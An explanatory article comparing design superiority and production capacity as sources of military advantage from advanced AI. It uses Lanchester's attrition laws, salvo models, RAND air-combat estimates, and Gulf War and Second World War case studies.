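# Weapons design versus mass production as the source of military advantage from advanced AI

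## What does it mean to win by better weapons or by more of them?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could strengthen an armed force by helping engineers and commanders produce better weapons and plans, or by helping factories make far more drones, robots and munitions. The same country may not lead in both. Suppose one side has the best AI in the world and a modest industry, while its rival has weaker AI and many times as many factories. Which side is stronger, and does the answer change if the war lasts two years instead of two weeks?

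In an invented example, one country's AI designs a new attack drone in a week, and its plants can build 1,000 a month. Its rival needs a year to design anything comparable and meanwhile builds 20,000 a month of an older type. Leaving aside losses and existing stocks, after a year the first country has 12,000 drones and the rival has 240,000. Which side has the advantage depends partly on whether the newer drone is good enough to make up for being outnumbered twenty to one. Time could favour either side. By the end of the year, the rival may be producing copies of a captured drone, or the first country may have used its AI to build more factories.

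Military analysts treat the choice between better weapons and more weapons as a contest between quality and quantity. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) lists it as one of four basic competitions that AI could affect, alongside hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence. People who expect AI to upend the balance of power often expect both quality and quantity to contribute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One camp expects the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to dominate everyone else through means that include new weapons and, listed separately, automated industry with an "explosion in production capacity". Another expects AI to take over much human work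 without giving any single actor the means to prevail over all others.

### The terms

*Design superiority* is an advantage that comes from each weapon, plan or tactic being better than the opponent's. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, gives some possible examples: materials that make a weapon harder to see on radar, batteries that make directed-energy weapons such as lasers practical, and sensors that find submarines. Better plans also count, because commanders who pick the right bridge to destroy get more out of the same bombs.

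*Production capacity* is the number of usable weapons an actor can build and replace in a given time. Because the weapons must be usable, a plant that finishes 1,000 airframes a day has a capacity of 30,000 drones a month only if motors, batteries and explosive charges arrive at the same rate. *Mass* is the number of weapons or units an actor can bring into a fight and keep there despite losses. An army with 10,000 drones in a warehouse but only 50 trained pilots has rather little mass.

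*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance on most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. On either definition, an AGI could design a new missile, write its guidance software and negotiate with suppliers, but it could not do the physical work of building the missile without machines. Some authors also include physical work in the term. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes the automation of physical labour in that transition. Defining AGI this way assumes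 part of the answer about production, because capable robots themselves increase production capacity.

*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between it and people might be as wide as the gap between people and fieldmice. An AGI could staff a missile laboratory with competent engineers who work around the clock, while a superintelligence might invent a missile defense that no human engineer would have thought of. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. He thinks it more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

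*Decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It requires far more than winning a border war with better drones. A country would have it if it could disarm every rival, nuclear forces included, and stop them from rearming. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses a narrower notion, decisive military advantage over states without superintelligence, but even that requires undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A country could also conceivably achieve world domination without conquest. Forethought considers one that outgrows the others until it produces nearly all of the world's output.

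A *first-mover advantage* is a gain that goes to whoever gets a capability first and that later arrivals cannot undo. Many people use the phrase for any early lead, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, aims to separate temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves. A company whose model is three months ahead gains only temporarily if its rivals then catch up, but the gap may widen if it spends those months securing the chips and factories on which the next lead depends. On the weapons side, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, see the mere expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover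 advantage as the driver of an all-out race. The main threat to such a lead is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first developer to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery.

### From an AI lead to armed force

Several steps separate a better AI model from a better army. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the usual cycle, in which battlefield observations prompt ideas, researchers establish the science, engineers design and build prototypes, testers check that they work, and factories scale up production for wide deployment. The force must then train people to use the new equipment and rewrite its *doctrine*, the agreed way it fights. Faster thinking helps at every step, though by very different amounts.

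| Step | What AI can shorten by thinking | What still takes materials, machines or time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading field reports, proposing concepts, narrowing down candidate materials | Making a new material in a laboratory and measuring it |
| Prototype | Drawings, simulations, control software | Ordering parts, machining, assembly |
| Test | Choosing which trials to run, analysing the results | Wind tunnels, test ranges, actual flights |
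| Factory | Laying out the line, finding suppliers, scheduling | Machine tools, raw materials, electricity, skilled workers or robots |
| Delivery | Routing and stock control | Ships, trucks, depots, distance |
| Training and doctrine | Simulators, manuals, draft tactics | Hours of practice, field exercises, decisions by commanders and legislatures |

A rough calculation shows why the right-hand column matters. Suppose a weapon needs 24 months to design, 6 to prototype, 12 to test, 18 to get into production, and 12 to deliver and train for. If the steps follow one another, the total is 72 months. An AI that cuts the design work to one month reduces the total to 49 months, so making design 24 times as fast saves only about a third of the time. If the AI also halves every later step, the total falls to 25 months. Much of the disagreement about AI and military power is therefore about how far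 analysis can replace physical work in the later steps, such as how many test flights a simulation can replace, or how much sooner a well-planned production line starts to deliver.

Lavelle expects the physical steps to limit progress. In Lavelle's view, skilled human intelligence is the scarcest input today, but once AGI makes it abundant, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and data from the field. Field data matters because an AI that receives no reports from the front will keep refining designs for conditions the enemy has already changed. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, which became a success only after pilots complained of its poor range and altitude performance and engineers gave it a different engine.

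Fearon makes a similar point about organisations in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms perform superbly, someone would still have to make countless small decisions to turn the idea into factories and production processes, and a military would have to make thousands more before it could use the swarms in operations. People and departments disagree about those decisions, and much of the relevant information is private. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) say the US military would have to coordinate changes in materiel, which covers the drones themselves, with changes in doctrine, organisation, training, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy.

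An actor can therefore lead at the start of the chain and trail at the end. Horowitz worries in the ChinaTalk interview that American companies will make breakthroughs that the US government is slow to adopt, and that China may get there later but adopt faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the example of tanks, which Britain introduced first and Germany later adopted more systematically. The paper otherwise expects a great deal from superintelligence, but it allows that even if superintelligence supplied the technical plan for a comprehensive missile defence, how fast a nation could build it might depend on the industry it already had.

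The chain is much shorter for software. A cyberattack needs no assembly line, and a guidance update can reach drones that are already in the field. In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, divides military AI into insight (finding the tanks in a satellite image), autonomy (moving a machine from place to place without a pilot) and decision support (helping a headquarters coordinate a battle). Much of this runs on equipment that armies already own. The software still has to be tested and soldiers have to trust it, but little has to be manufactured, so a lead in AI can bring a larger advantage sooner.

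### Who might gain

Three kinds of actor could come out ahead, and each depends on a different part of the chain.

A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable AI models of its time. Current examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a company would gain if its models could do something no rival could match and it could get the results built and fielded before others caught up or a government intervened.

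A *manufacturing state* already has the factories, suppliers and workers, and China is the clearest example. It would benefit if the number of weapons decided the outcome, and if it got good enough AI before its opponents could turn better AI into weapons.

The *first automator of industry* is whoever first gets robots and factories to build more robots and factories with little human labour. It would gain an advantage if its stock of them grew fast enough to overtake everyone else's before others copied the method.

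One actor could fill more than one of these roles. A manufacturing state might automate first, and a frontier AI company might work so closely with its government that the two act as one. Separate actors could also trade with each other. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing German machines to build new kinds of robot. Who profits from this depends partly on how many AI companies compete to sell the advice.

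### Where design and production overlap

A weapon's price depends partly on its design. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually into its target. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the price of one Javelin, an American guided anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 FPV drones. If only one drone in ten succeeds, that is 13 successes for the price of a single missile. The drone in this example may be the worse weapon per shot, but it is the better one for a given budget because of design choices such as using cheap commercial parts and doing without a costly launcher.

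Military planners call a weapon *attritable* if it is cheap enough that losing many in combat is acceptable. Osburg and colleagues describe attritable systems as costing orders of magnitude less than today's purpose-built military platforms while remaining good enough for their part of the mission. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" to describe how accurate weapons have become cheap enough to use in quantity, so that a force no longer has to choose between accuracy and numbers. Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) are more sceptical of spending money this way. In *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, they call the Pentagon's recent programmes for cheap uncrewed systems a wager and examine the value of superior-performance weapons.

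Durability is a similar design choice. Lavelle proposes that the US military buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and buy it steadily. When technology moves quickly, a weapon built to last thirty years is out of date for most of that time, and regular orders keep factories ready to switch to the next design. The choice of how long weapons should last therefore also affects how much industry will exist when a war starts.

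AI can also improve factories directly. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI with electricity, which affected military power through many separate applications, such as communications, and by raising industrial productivity, so that countries could produce more for war. An AI that finds a quicker way to wind electric motors may add more drones to an arsenal than a year's work on the drone's design.

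One way to separate the two kinds of advantage is to imagine that each side suddenly has all of the other's blueprints, software and factory manuals. Any advantage that disappears once both sides have put them to use came from design, and the rest came from production. By this test, a cheap drone gives its inventor a design advantage until the rival can copy it. After that, its low price helps whichever side has more factories to build it in.

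## How much quality can greater numbers offset?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote two equations for a battle in which both sides shoot at targets they can see. M. Osipov independently developed similar mathematics in Russia. Analysts still start from these equations when they ask how many cheap weapons it takes to beat a few good ones. The equations leave out a great deal, but each omission fairly clearly favours either quality or numbers.

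### The square law

Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers, tanks or aircraft that two sides still have. Each of A's units destroys α enemy units per hour, and each of B's destroys β. Then:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The first line means that side A loses units faster when more enemies are shooting at it, or when each of them shoots better. To find out who wins, multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides become −αβAB, so αA² and βB² must fall at the same speed, and the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle:

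αA² − βB² = constant

If the constant is positive, B runs out of units first, because the expression would be negative if A reached zero while B still had units left. When B reaches zero, αA² equals the constant, which gives the number of A's surviving units.

A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If one side doubles its force, it hits the enemy twice as often, and each of its units initially lasts twice as long because the enemy has to spread the same fire over twice as many targets. Doubling the accuracy of every gun also doubles the hits, but it doesn't spread out the enemy's fire.

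The lethality ratio, α/β, is how many times faster one side's unit destroys enemy units than an enemy unit destroys that side's. A side facing r times its own number needs a ratio above r² to win, which means more than 4 against twice as many enemies and more than 100 against ten times as many. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that a ratio of exactly r² produces a stalemate in which both forces dwindle away together.

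A quality ratio of 100 is more attainable than it sounds, because improvements in attack and in survival multiply. An aircraft reaches it if it kills ten times as fast and is ten times as hard to kill.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, works through a case that loosely resembles the tank battle of Kursk in 1943, in which 200 units face 100 that are each three times as effective. The larger force wins with 100 units left. If the smaller force can split the larger one into two groups of 100 and fight them one after the other, it beats the first group with about 82 units left and the second with about 58. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. A side facing ten times its number needs units 100 times as effective to match the enemy if they come all at once, but only 10 times as effective if they come in ten equal waves. A country that builds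 ten times as many drones as its opponent and sends them into battle as they leave the factory may therefore waste much of its advantage.

MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the average quality of its units times the square of their total number. A force of 100 jets with a quality of 9 has a strength of 9 × 100² = 90,000. Adding 100 unarmed decoys that the enemy cannot tell from the jets lowers average quality to 4.5 but doubles strength to 4.5 × 200² = 180,000, the same gain as making every jet twice as lethal. The gain disappears if the enemy learns to recognise the decoys. This is one reason to pair mass with deception, as Burdette and six co-authors at RAND advise the US military to do with AI.

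### Adding production to the equations

Lanchester's basic model has no reinforcements, so it describes a single battle better than a long war. MacKay notes that adding them keeps the mathematics easy. Let side A receive P new units a month and side B receive Q, and measure α and β per month as well:

dA/dt = P − βB

dB/dt = Q − αA

Side A then wins in the long run if √α·A + P/√β is greater than √β·B + Q/√α, where A and B are the starting forces. If both sides start with almost no forces, the condition reduces to α/β > (Q/P)². The square rule then applies to production rates, so a side whose enemy builds ten times as many weapons needs weapons more than 100 times as lethal to win. This assumes that everything built reaches the fight and that neither side bombs the other's plants.

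The formula also shows that production matters most in a slow war of attrition, while a short, intense war depends mostly on the weapons each side already has. Suppose two air forces fly equally good aircraft, and each aircraft destroys one enemy aircraft every ten months on average. A head start of 1,000 aircraft is then worth as much as building 100 more a month than the enemy. If the fighting is ten times as intense, so that each aircraft destroys one enemy aircraft a month, the same head start is worth as much as building 1,000 more a month.

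FPV drones do not fit these equations well. A drone that destroys itself on its first flight is more like a shell than an aircraft, so the "unit" is arguably the crew that launches it. Ten times as many drones let the same crews fire more often or for longer, but do not force the enemy to spread its fire over ten times as many targets. To gain the full square advantage, a side also needs more crews or launchers, or drones that can fight without them.

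### RAND's cheap aircraft against better ones

The RAND study, whose figures ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises, applies the square law to air combat. The study's historical case is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang in 1945. RAND puts the jet's lethality ratio at roughly 9 to 1. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage, since 3² = 9.

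The RAND team suspects that 9 to 1 is about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing. This is the weakest step in the argument. One pair of aircraft from the last months of a war cannot establish a ceiling. Engineers on both sides in 1945 also worked from much the same science, which might not be true if one country had far better AI. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes an earlier RAND analysis of air combat with China that gave one side a 27-to-1 advantage in quality, and the side with greater numbers still won. If 27 is a lethality ratio, it takes 5.2 times as many aircraft to offset it, because 5.2² is about 27.

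RAND's forward-looking example sets 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones, again with a lethality ratio of 9. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them survive, which is the square root of the difference in strength (92,500). They lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300 fighters.

ScienceBlog describes the better fighter as killing nine aircraft for every one lost, but the lethality ratio compares how fast one aircraft on each side kills, not the two sides' total losses. If each fighter destroyed nine drones before being lost, 300 fighters could destroy 2,700 drones, and a force of 950 would lose. Because the drones have more aircraft shooting, they lose only about 2.2 for each fighter they destroy over the whole battle.

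The result is close enough that a small change in numbers can reverse it. With 850 drones instead of 950, the 300 fighters would win and have about 99 left. With 1,900 drones, the drone side would win and lose only about 227, roughly a third of what it loses with 950, so sending more cheap aircraft can reduce the number lost.

Whether buying numbers makes sense depends on price. RAND estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed American jet. At that ratio, 950 robotic aircraft cost as much as about 202 J-20s. If each of the 300 better fighters cost as much as a J-20, the drone side would win while spending about a third less. With equal budgets, an aircraft that costs k times as much must be more than k² times as lethal to win, which is about 22 times in this case. The robotic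 aircraft is cheaper partly because it needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training. An air force could also store robotic aircraft for years, as it does missiles, and test them only occasionally.

Alongside Horowitz's "precise mass", defence writers use "affordable mass" to mean the number of useful aircraft a given budget can put in the air. McNally (2025), in *The Affordable Mass the Air Force Is Looking For*, argues that the US Air Force cannot overcome the range and numbers of China's air force by buying crewed aircraft alone, and describes the US service's experiments with autonomous combat aircraft as a search for affordable mass.

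Autonomous aircraft may not stay affordable. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, which extends a well-known study of rising fighter prices, finds that they could be a cheaper alternative to crewed fighters but warns that their own costs could grow. Its figures also exclude development and upkeep, and sustaining the American F-35 fighter is estimated to cost $1.58 trillion. Against an opponent with a 9-to-1 advantage in quality, the cheap aircraft must cost no more than a third as much as the better fighter. If added sensors and stealth coatings push its price above that, the better fighter becomes the better purchase.

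### The linear law

Lanchester thought that older kinds of combat followed a different rule. When soldiers fight hand to hand in a narrow pass, perhaps only 20 on each side can reach the enemy at once, and the rest of the larger army can only replace the fallen. Each side then loses soldiers at a steady rate, and its strength is its quality times its numbers. An army outnumbered ten to one therefore needs soldiers who are ten times as lethal to match its enemy.

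The same result holds for artillery that fires into an area without seeing its targets. A shell landing at random in a wood hits more soldiers if more of them are there. A side that doubles its numbers fires twice as much but also gives the enemy twice as many targets, so the added firepower is its only benefit from the extra troops. MacKay adds that spreading out works like armour, because dispersing a force over twice the area halves the effect of the enemy's fire.

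A force is best placed when it can aim and its enemy has to fire blind. The analyst Seymour Deitchman modelled an ambush of this kind in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), using the square law's equation for the hidden side's fire and the area-fire equation for the exposed side's. As the ambushers take losses, blind fire hits the remaining ones less often. Under these equations, a hidden side outnumbered r to one needs each fighter to start out only r²/2 times as deadly as each enemy soldier to match the exposed side. Ten ambushers can therefore beat 100 soldiers if they start out a little more than 50 times as deadly, which is much easier to manage from behind cover than in a duel.

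Even with good visibility, the larger force cannot always use its numbers. MacKay considers a small, technically superior force surrounded by so many enemies that it always has targets, while the enemies get in each other's way and cannot all fire. If ten superior aircraft fight 100 with a lethality ratio of 30, the larger side wins easily under the square law, since 30 × 10² is only 3,000 and 100² is 10,000. But if only one attacker at a time can shoot at each superior aircraft, the ten will have cut the 100 to about 22 by the time they are down to five. The five can then win even under the square law, because 30 × 5² is 750 and 22² is less than 500.

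Much therefore depends on whether AI makes aimed fire easier. If both sides have cameras and image recognition that find hidden troops, combat moves towards the square law, which favours numbers. If only one side has them, that side can aim while the other has to guess where to fire. The RAND team doubts that finding will simply prevail over hiding. It expects AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. It also notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no amount of computing power is guaranteed to solve the problem quickly enough.

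### Salvos of missiles

Lanchester's equations treat fire as a steady stream of small blows, which suits rifles and tank guns. Warships fire missiles in a few large bursts, and the target can shoot some of them down. For this kind of fight Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, published the salvo equations in 1995. If A attacking ships each fire m accurate missiles, B defending ships each intercept d of them, and it takes h hits to put a ship out of action, then one salvo costs the defender

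(mA − dB) / h

ships, with zero as the minimum and B as the maximum. A matching equation gives the attacker's losses from the return salvo.

Subtracting the interceptions creates a threshold below which an attack does no damage. If three destroyers can each intercept six missiles and survive one hit but not two, they can stop all 18 missiles from nine small boats that fire two each. With three more boats, the attackers fire 24 missiles and six get through, enough to put all three destroyers out of action. The threshold can also favor quality, since destroyers that could each intercept eight missiles would stop all 24.

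Quality also has to improve in several ways at once to offset greater numbers. Suppose one ship can fire twice as many missiles as an ordinary ship, intercept twice as many and withstand twice as many hits. In the salvo equations, if it fights two ordinary ships, each side loses the same share of its force. A ship that is twice as good in only one of these ways loses a larger share than the two ordinary ships do.

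The equations assume that both sides' salvos are in the air together, so firing first can change the outcome. Suppose the three destroyers detect the twelve boats early and each fires four missiles. If the boats cannot stop the missiles and one hit sinks a boat, all twelve sink before they can launch. Sensors and range can therefore matter more than the number of ships. The salvo equations also suit waves of attack drones against air defences better than the square law does, because the defender's main problem is shooting down enough drones before the rest arrive.

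### Stealth and empty magazines

Stealth and long range can let one side shoot when the other cannot shoot back, as American forces often did in the 1991 Gulf War. In the square law, this makes β, the lethality of the side that cannot shoot back, close to zero. The lethality ratio is then so large that almost no numerical advantage can offset it. This is the most serious way quality can overcome the r² advantage of numbers.

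However, the square law also assumes unlimited ammunition, and numbers matter somewhat more when ammunition is limited. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014) describes an earlier RAND scenario for an air battle over Taiwan in which every long-range American missile hit and every Chinese missile missed. China's numbers still overwhelmed the American force. RAND chose these unrealistic assumptions to show the effect of limits on how many aircraft the United States could buy and how often they could fly. Ten fighters with eight missiles each can shoot down at most 80 aircraft before they must rearm. If 120 come, at least 40 get through to the tankers and airfields. More fighters, or more missiles per fighter, would reduce that number, but better missiles would not.

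### Stephen Biddle and force employment

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that success in battle depends more on *force employment*, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, than on the numbers and weapons themselves. Since 1918 the most successful armies have relied on what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other units suppress the enemy with fire. Defenders hold positions in depth with reserves behind them. These methods give the enemy few chances to aim and rarely let it use its full numbers.

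Biddle's cases include the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through British trenches without a large overall advantage in troops or technology, and Operation Goodwood in 1944, in which a much larger British armoured force failed to break through deep German defences in Normandy. Counting weapons would not have predicted either result. But Biddle's theory also implies limits to quality, because better weapons are deadliest against troops who stand in the open and gain much less against troops who have learned to hide. Superior design would therefore help most against badly trained armies, and a skilled army could reduce its effect even before inventing a countermeasure.

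Models give a similar result. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) treats each force as a network whose parts can send help to one another. A force with an optimised network could defeat an equally large opponent with more firepower. However, the opponent's network was random, which no competent army's would be. According to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), a German research project ran about 5,000 simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed naval craft and found that the results depended less on the number or quality of the craft than on how well their capabilities worked together. Tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

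If AI improves coordination, it can do so for cheap drones as well as expensive ones, and the side with the better planning software benefits. Better software is a form of design superiority in the broad sense, but it helps every unit in the force, so a large force gains more from it in absolute terms than a small one.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester's model fits some historical battles better than others. MacKay cites a 1954 analysis by J. H. Engel that fits it to the battle of Iwo Jima, but finds the fit to Kursk and the 1944 Ardennes campaign rather poor. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a similar split using a newer method. For the German force at Kursk, Lanchester's square law predicted worse than guessing the average. For the American force at Iwo Jima, it did about as well as the newer model in one of three scenarios and worse in the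 other two.

MacKay gives a plausible reason. The model assumes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and armies in that situation seldom keep accurate daily records. Where good records exist, they tend to describe many small fights instead of one large one. Chance also affects outcomes, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points to weather, misjudgement and equipment failure, which a deterministic model leaves out. Chance matters most in close contests such as 300 against 950, where it could reverse the result.

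Some researchers have estimated the exponent from battle data. In a general version proposed by Jerome Bracken, a side's strength is its quality times its numbers raised to some power, where an exponent of 2 gives the square law and 1 the linear law. The best-fitting exponent varies widely between battles. D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7, at which extra numbers help even less than under the linear law. The table shows how much the exponent affects the quality that a smaller force needs.

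| Enemy's numerical advantage | Ratio needed, square law | Ratio needed, linear law | Ratio needed, power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 to 1 | 25 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 to 1 | 400 | 20 | 8 |

The low figures on the right come from fitting past battles, in which the larger side was often attacking prepared defences, so they may understate the value of greater numbers between equally exposed forces. Lanchester devised the square law with air combat in mind, and it is a more reasonable guide for aircraft over open water than for infantry, because the aircraft have no woods or trenches to hide in. Surprise and limited ammunition can still make its predictions wrong. On land, where troops can dig in and disperse, a side outnumbered ten to one may need weapons closer to ten times as good than to a hundred times.

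## What happened when better weapons met more weapons in past wars?

The attrition equations give how much better a smaller force would need to be, but only history can show whether any force has been that much better. People who expect AI to win wars through better design often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Those who expect production to matter more usually cite the Second World War, and both sides can cite the atomic bomb.

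### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth. In this account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He suggests that if superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

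The troop numbers in this account are doubtful. Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) cites a US Air Force survey that found at most 336,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre when the war began, against a coalition force of 605,000 that later grew to 795,000. American intelligence had estimated 545,000 by assuming Iraqi units were at full strength, but many soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned. The US Marine Corps' *Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* gives a similar figure of at most 350,000, based on captured Iraqi records. Perhaps 183,000 remained when the ground attack began, according to a congressional estimate in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. Mueller also thinks only a few thousand Iraqis died. Iraq had more tanks, 5,500 against 3,113 by the count in Wikipedia's *Gulf War*, but the coalition had more troops as well as better weapons, so the war as a whole is poor evidence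 that quality can beat greater numbers.

Some battles of the 1991 Gulf War come closer to a test of better weapons against more weapons. At 73 Easting, three troops of US cavalry with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a larger brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard during a sandstorm. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, uses this battle to explain why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the whole war. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War, and even the best published forecast had been too high by a factor of three.

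Advanced tanks cannot be the whole explanation, because US Marines in tanks from the 1960s, most of them without thermal sights, had fewer losses than the Army. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-built T-72s. Mueller's explanation, that the Iraqis had little will to fight, fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers. But Biddle estimates that divisions with at least 600 surviving tanks resisted, and at 73 Easting the Republican Guard even counterattacked after dark.

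However, the Guard had prepared badly. Its crews had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which made their positions visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop American shells. Its outposts sent no warning, and many crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. Biddle reports computer simulations of the battle with these two mistakes corrected, or with some of the American advantages removed.

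| Version of the battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but are still badly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis are well dug in but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis are well dug in and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, but US tanks have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, but no thermal sights and no US control of the air | 40 |
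| Both mistakes, but the US formation arrives strung out | more than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raises US losses at least twentyfold, and so does removing both American technologies. Correcting the mistakes also cuts Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. With the same equipment, the Americans then go from destroying 43 vehicles for each one they lose to losing more than they destroy.

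These results probably overstate how easily Iraq could have done better. The simulation gives the Iraqis American standards of skill in everything except the two mistakes, so the version without mistakes amounts to American crews in Iraqi tanks. The simulated cavalry also attacks exactly as it did in 1991, whereas a real commander who found an alert, well-protected brigade might have waited for aircraft and the heavier divisions following behind.

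The political scientist Daryl Press argued that the coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to produce a one-sided victory. He pointed to the Burqan oil field, where poorly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi shells failed to penetrate the front armour of American M1 tanks. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies that the Marines had the easier task of defending, and that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin destroyed four M1s with no more than 11 hits. Biddle adds that Press explains why the victory was lopsided, but not why the coalition's losses were so much lower than in earlier lopsided victories. Biddle has the better evidence on losses, but Press could still be right that the coalition would have won with either advantage alone.

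Biddle argues that better weapons help most against unskilled armies. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's comparison works for an opponent as careless as Iraq but much less well for a competent one. China's armed forces may not have recognised the importance of skill. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that their documents mention better personnel but treat joint operations between the services as the main lesson. Biddle accepts that future weapons could change the pattern. For instance, a superintelligence might find openings in a defence that good human officers consider sound.

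The war also provides little evidence about production. The coalition arrived with thousands of modern vehicles that its factories had already built, and Iraq, under a United Nations embargo, could not replace its losses.

### Aircraft and tanks in the Second World War

In the Second World War both sides could replace their losses for years, but the Allies could replace far more. The aircraft figures below are economic historian Mark Harrison's, from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Rüstungsproduktion der wichtigsten kriegführenden Mächte von 1942 bis 1944* (2015). The tank figures come from the History Learning Site.

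| Country | Aircraft built, 1942–44 | Tanks built, 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 153,100 | 25,000 |
| Soviet Union | 84,800 | 24,700 |
| Britain | 61,600 | 8,600 |
| Germany | 65,000 | 6,300 |
| Japan | 40,700 | 1,200 |

The three Allies built 2.8 times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan. Under the square law, Axis aircraft would have had to be about eight times as lethal to compensate. If they had all been as good as the Me 262 jet, which RAND rates at 9 to 1, they might have narrowly offset the Allies' numbers, but Germany built only about 1,400 Me 262s.

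*Resource mobilization for World War II* recounts that Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed planning at the US War Production Board, thought in 1946 that the output figures were probably enough to convey the essentials of the war. Those figures fit the later years better than the early ones. Germany and Japan had much smaller economies than their opponents, yet at times they appeared close to complete success. Harrison (1998) attributes their overwhelming early victories to strategy and fighting power, singling out their generals and the combat quality of their armies. For the first two or three years, then, the smaller side did well mainly because it fought better, and better weapons were only part of the reason.

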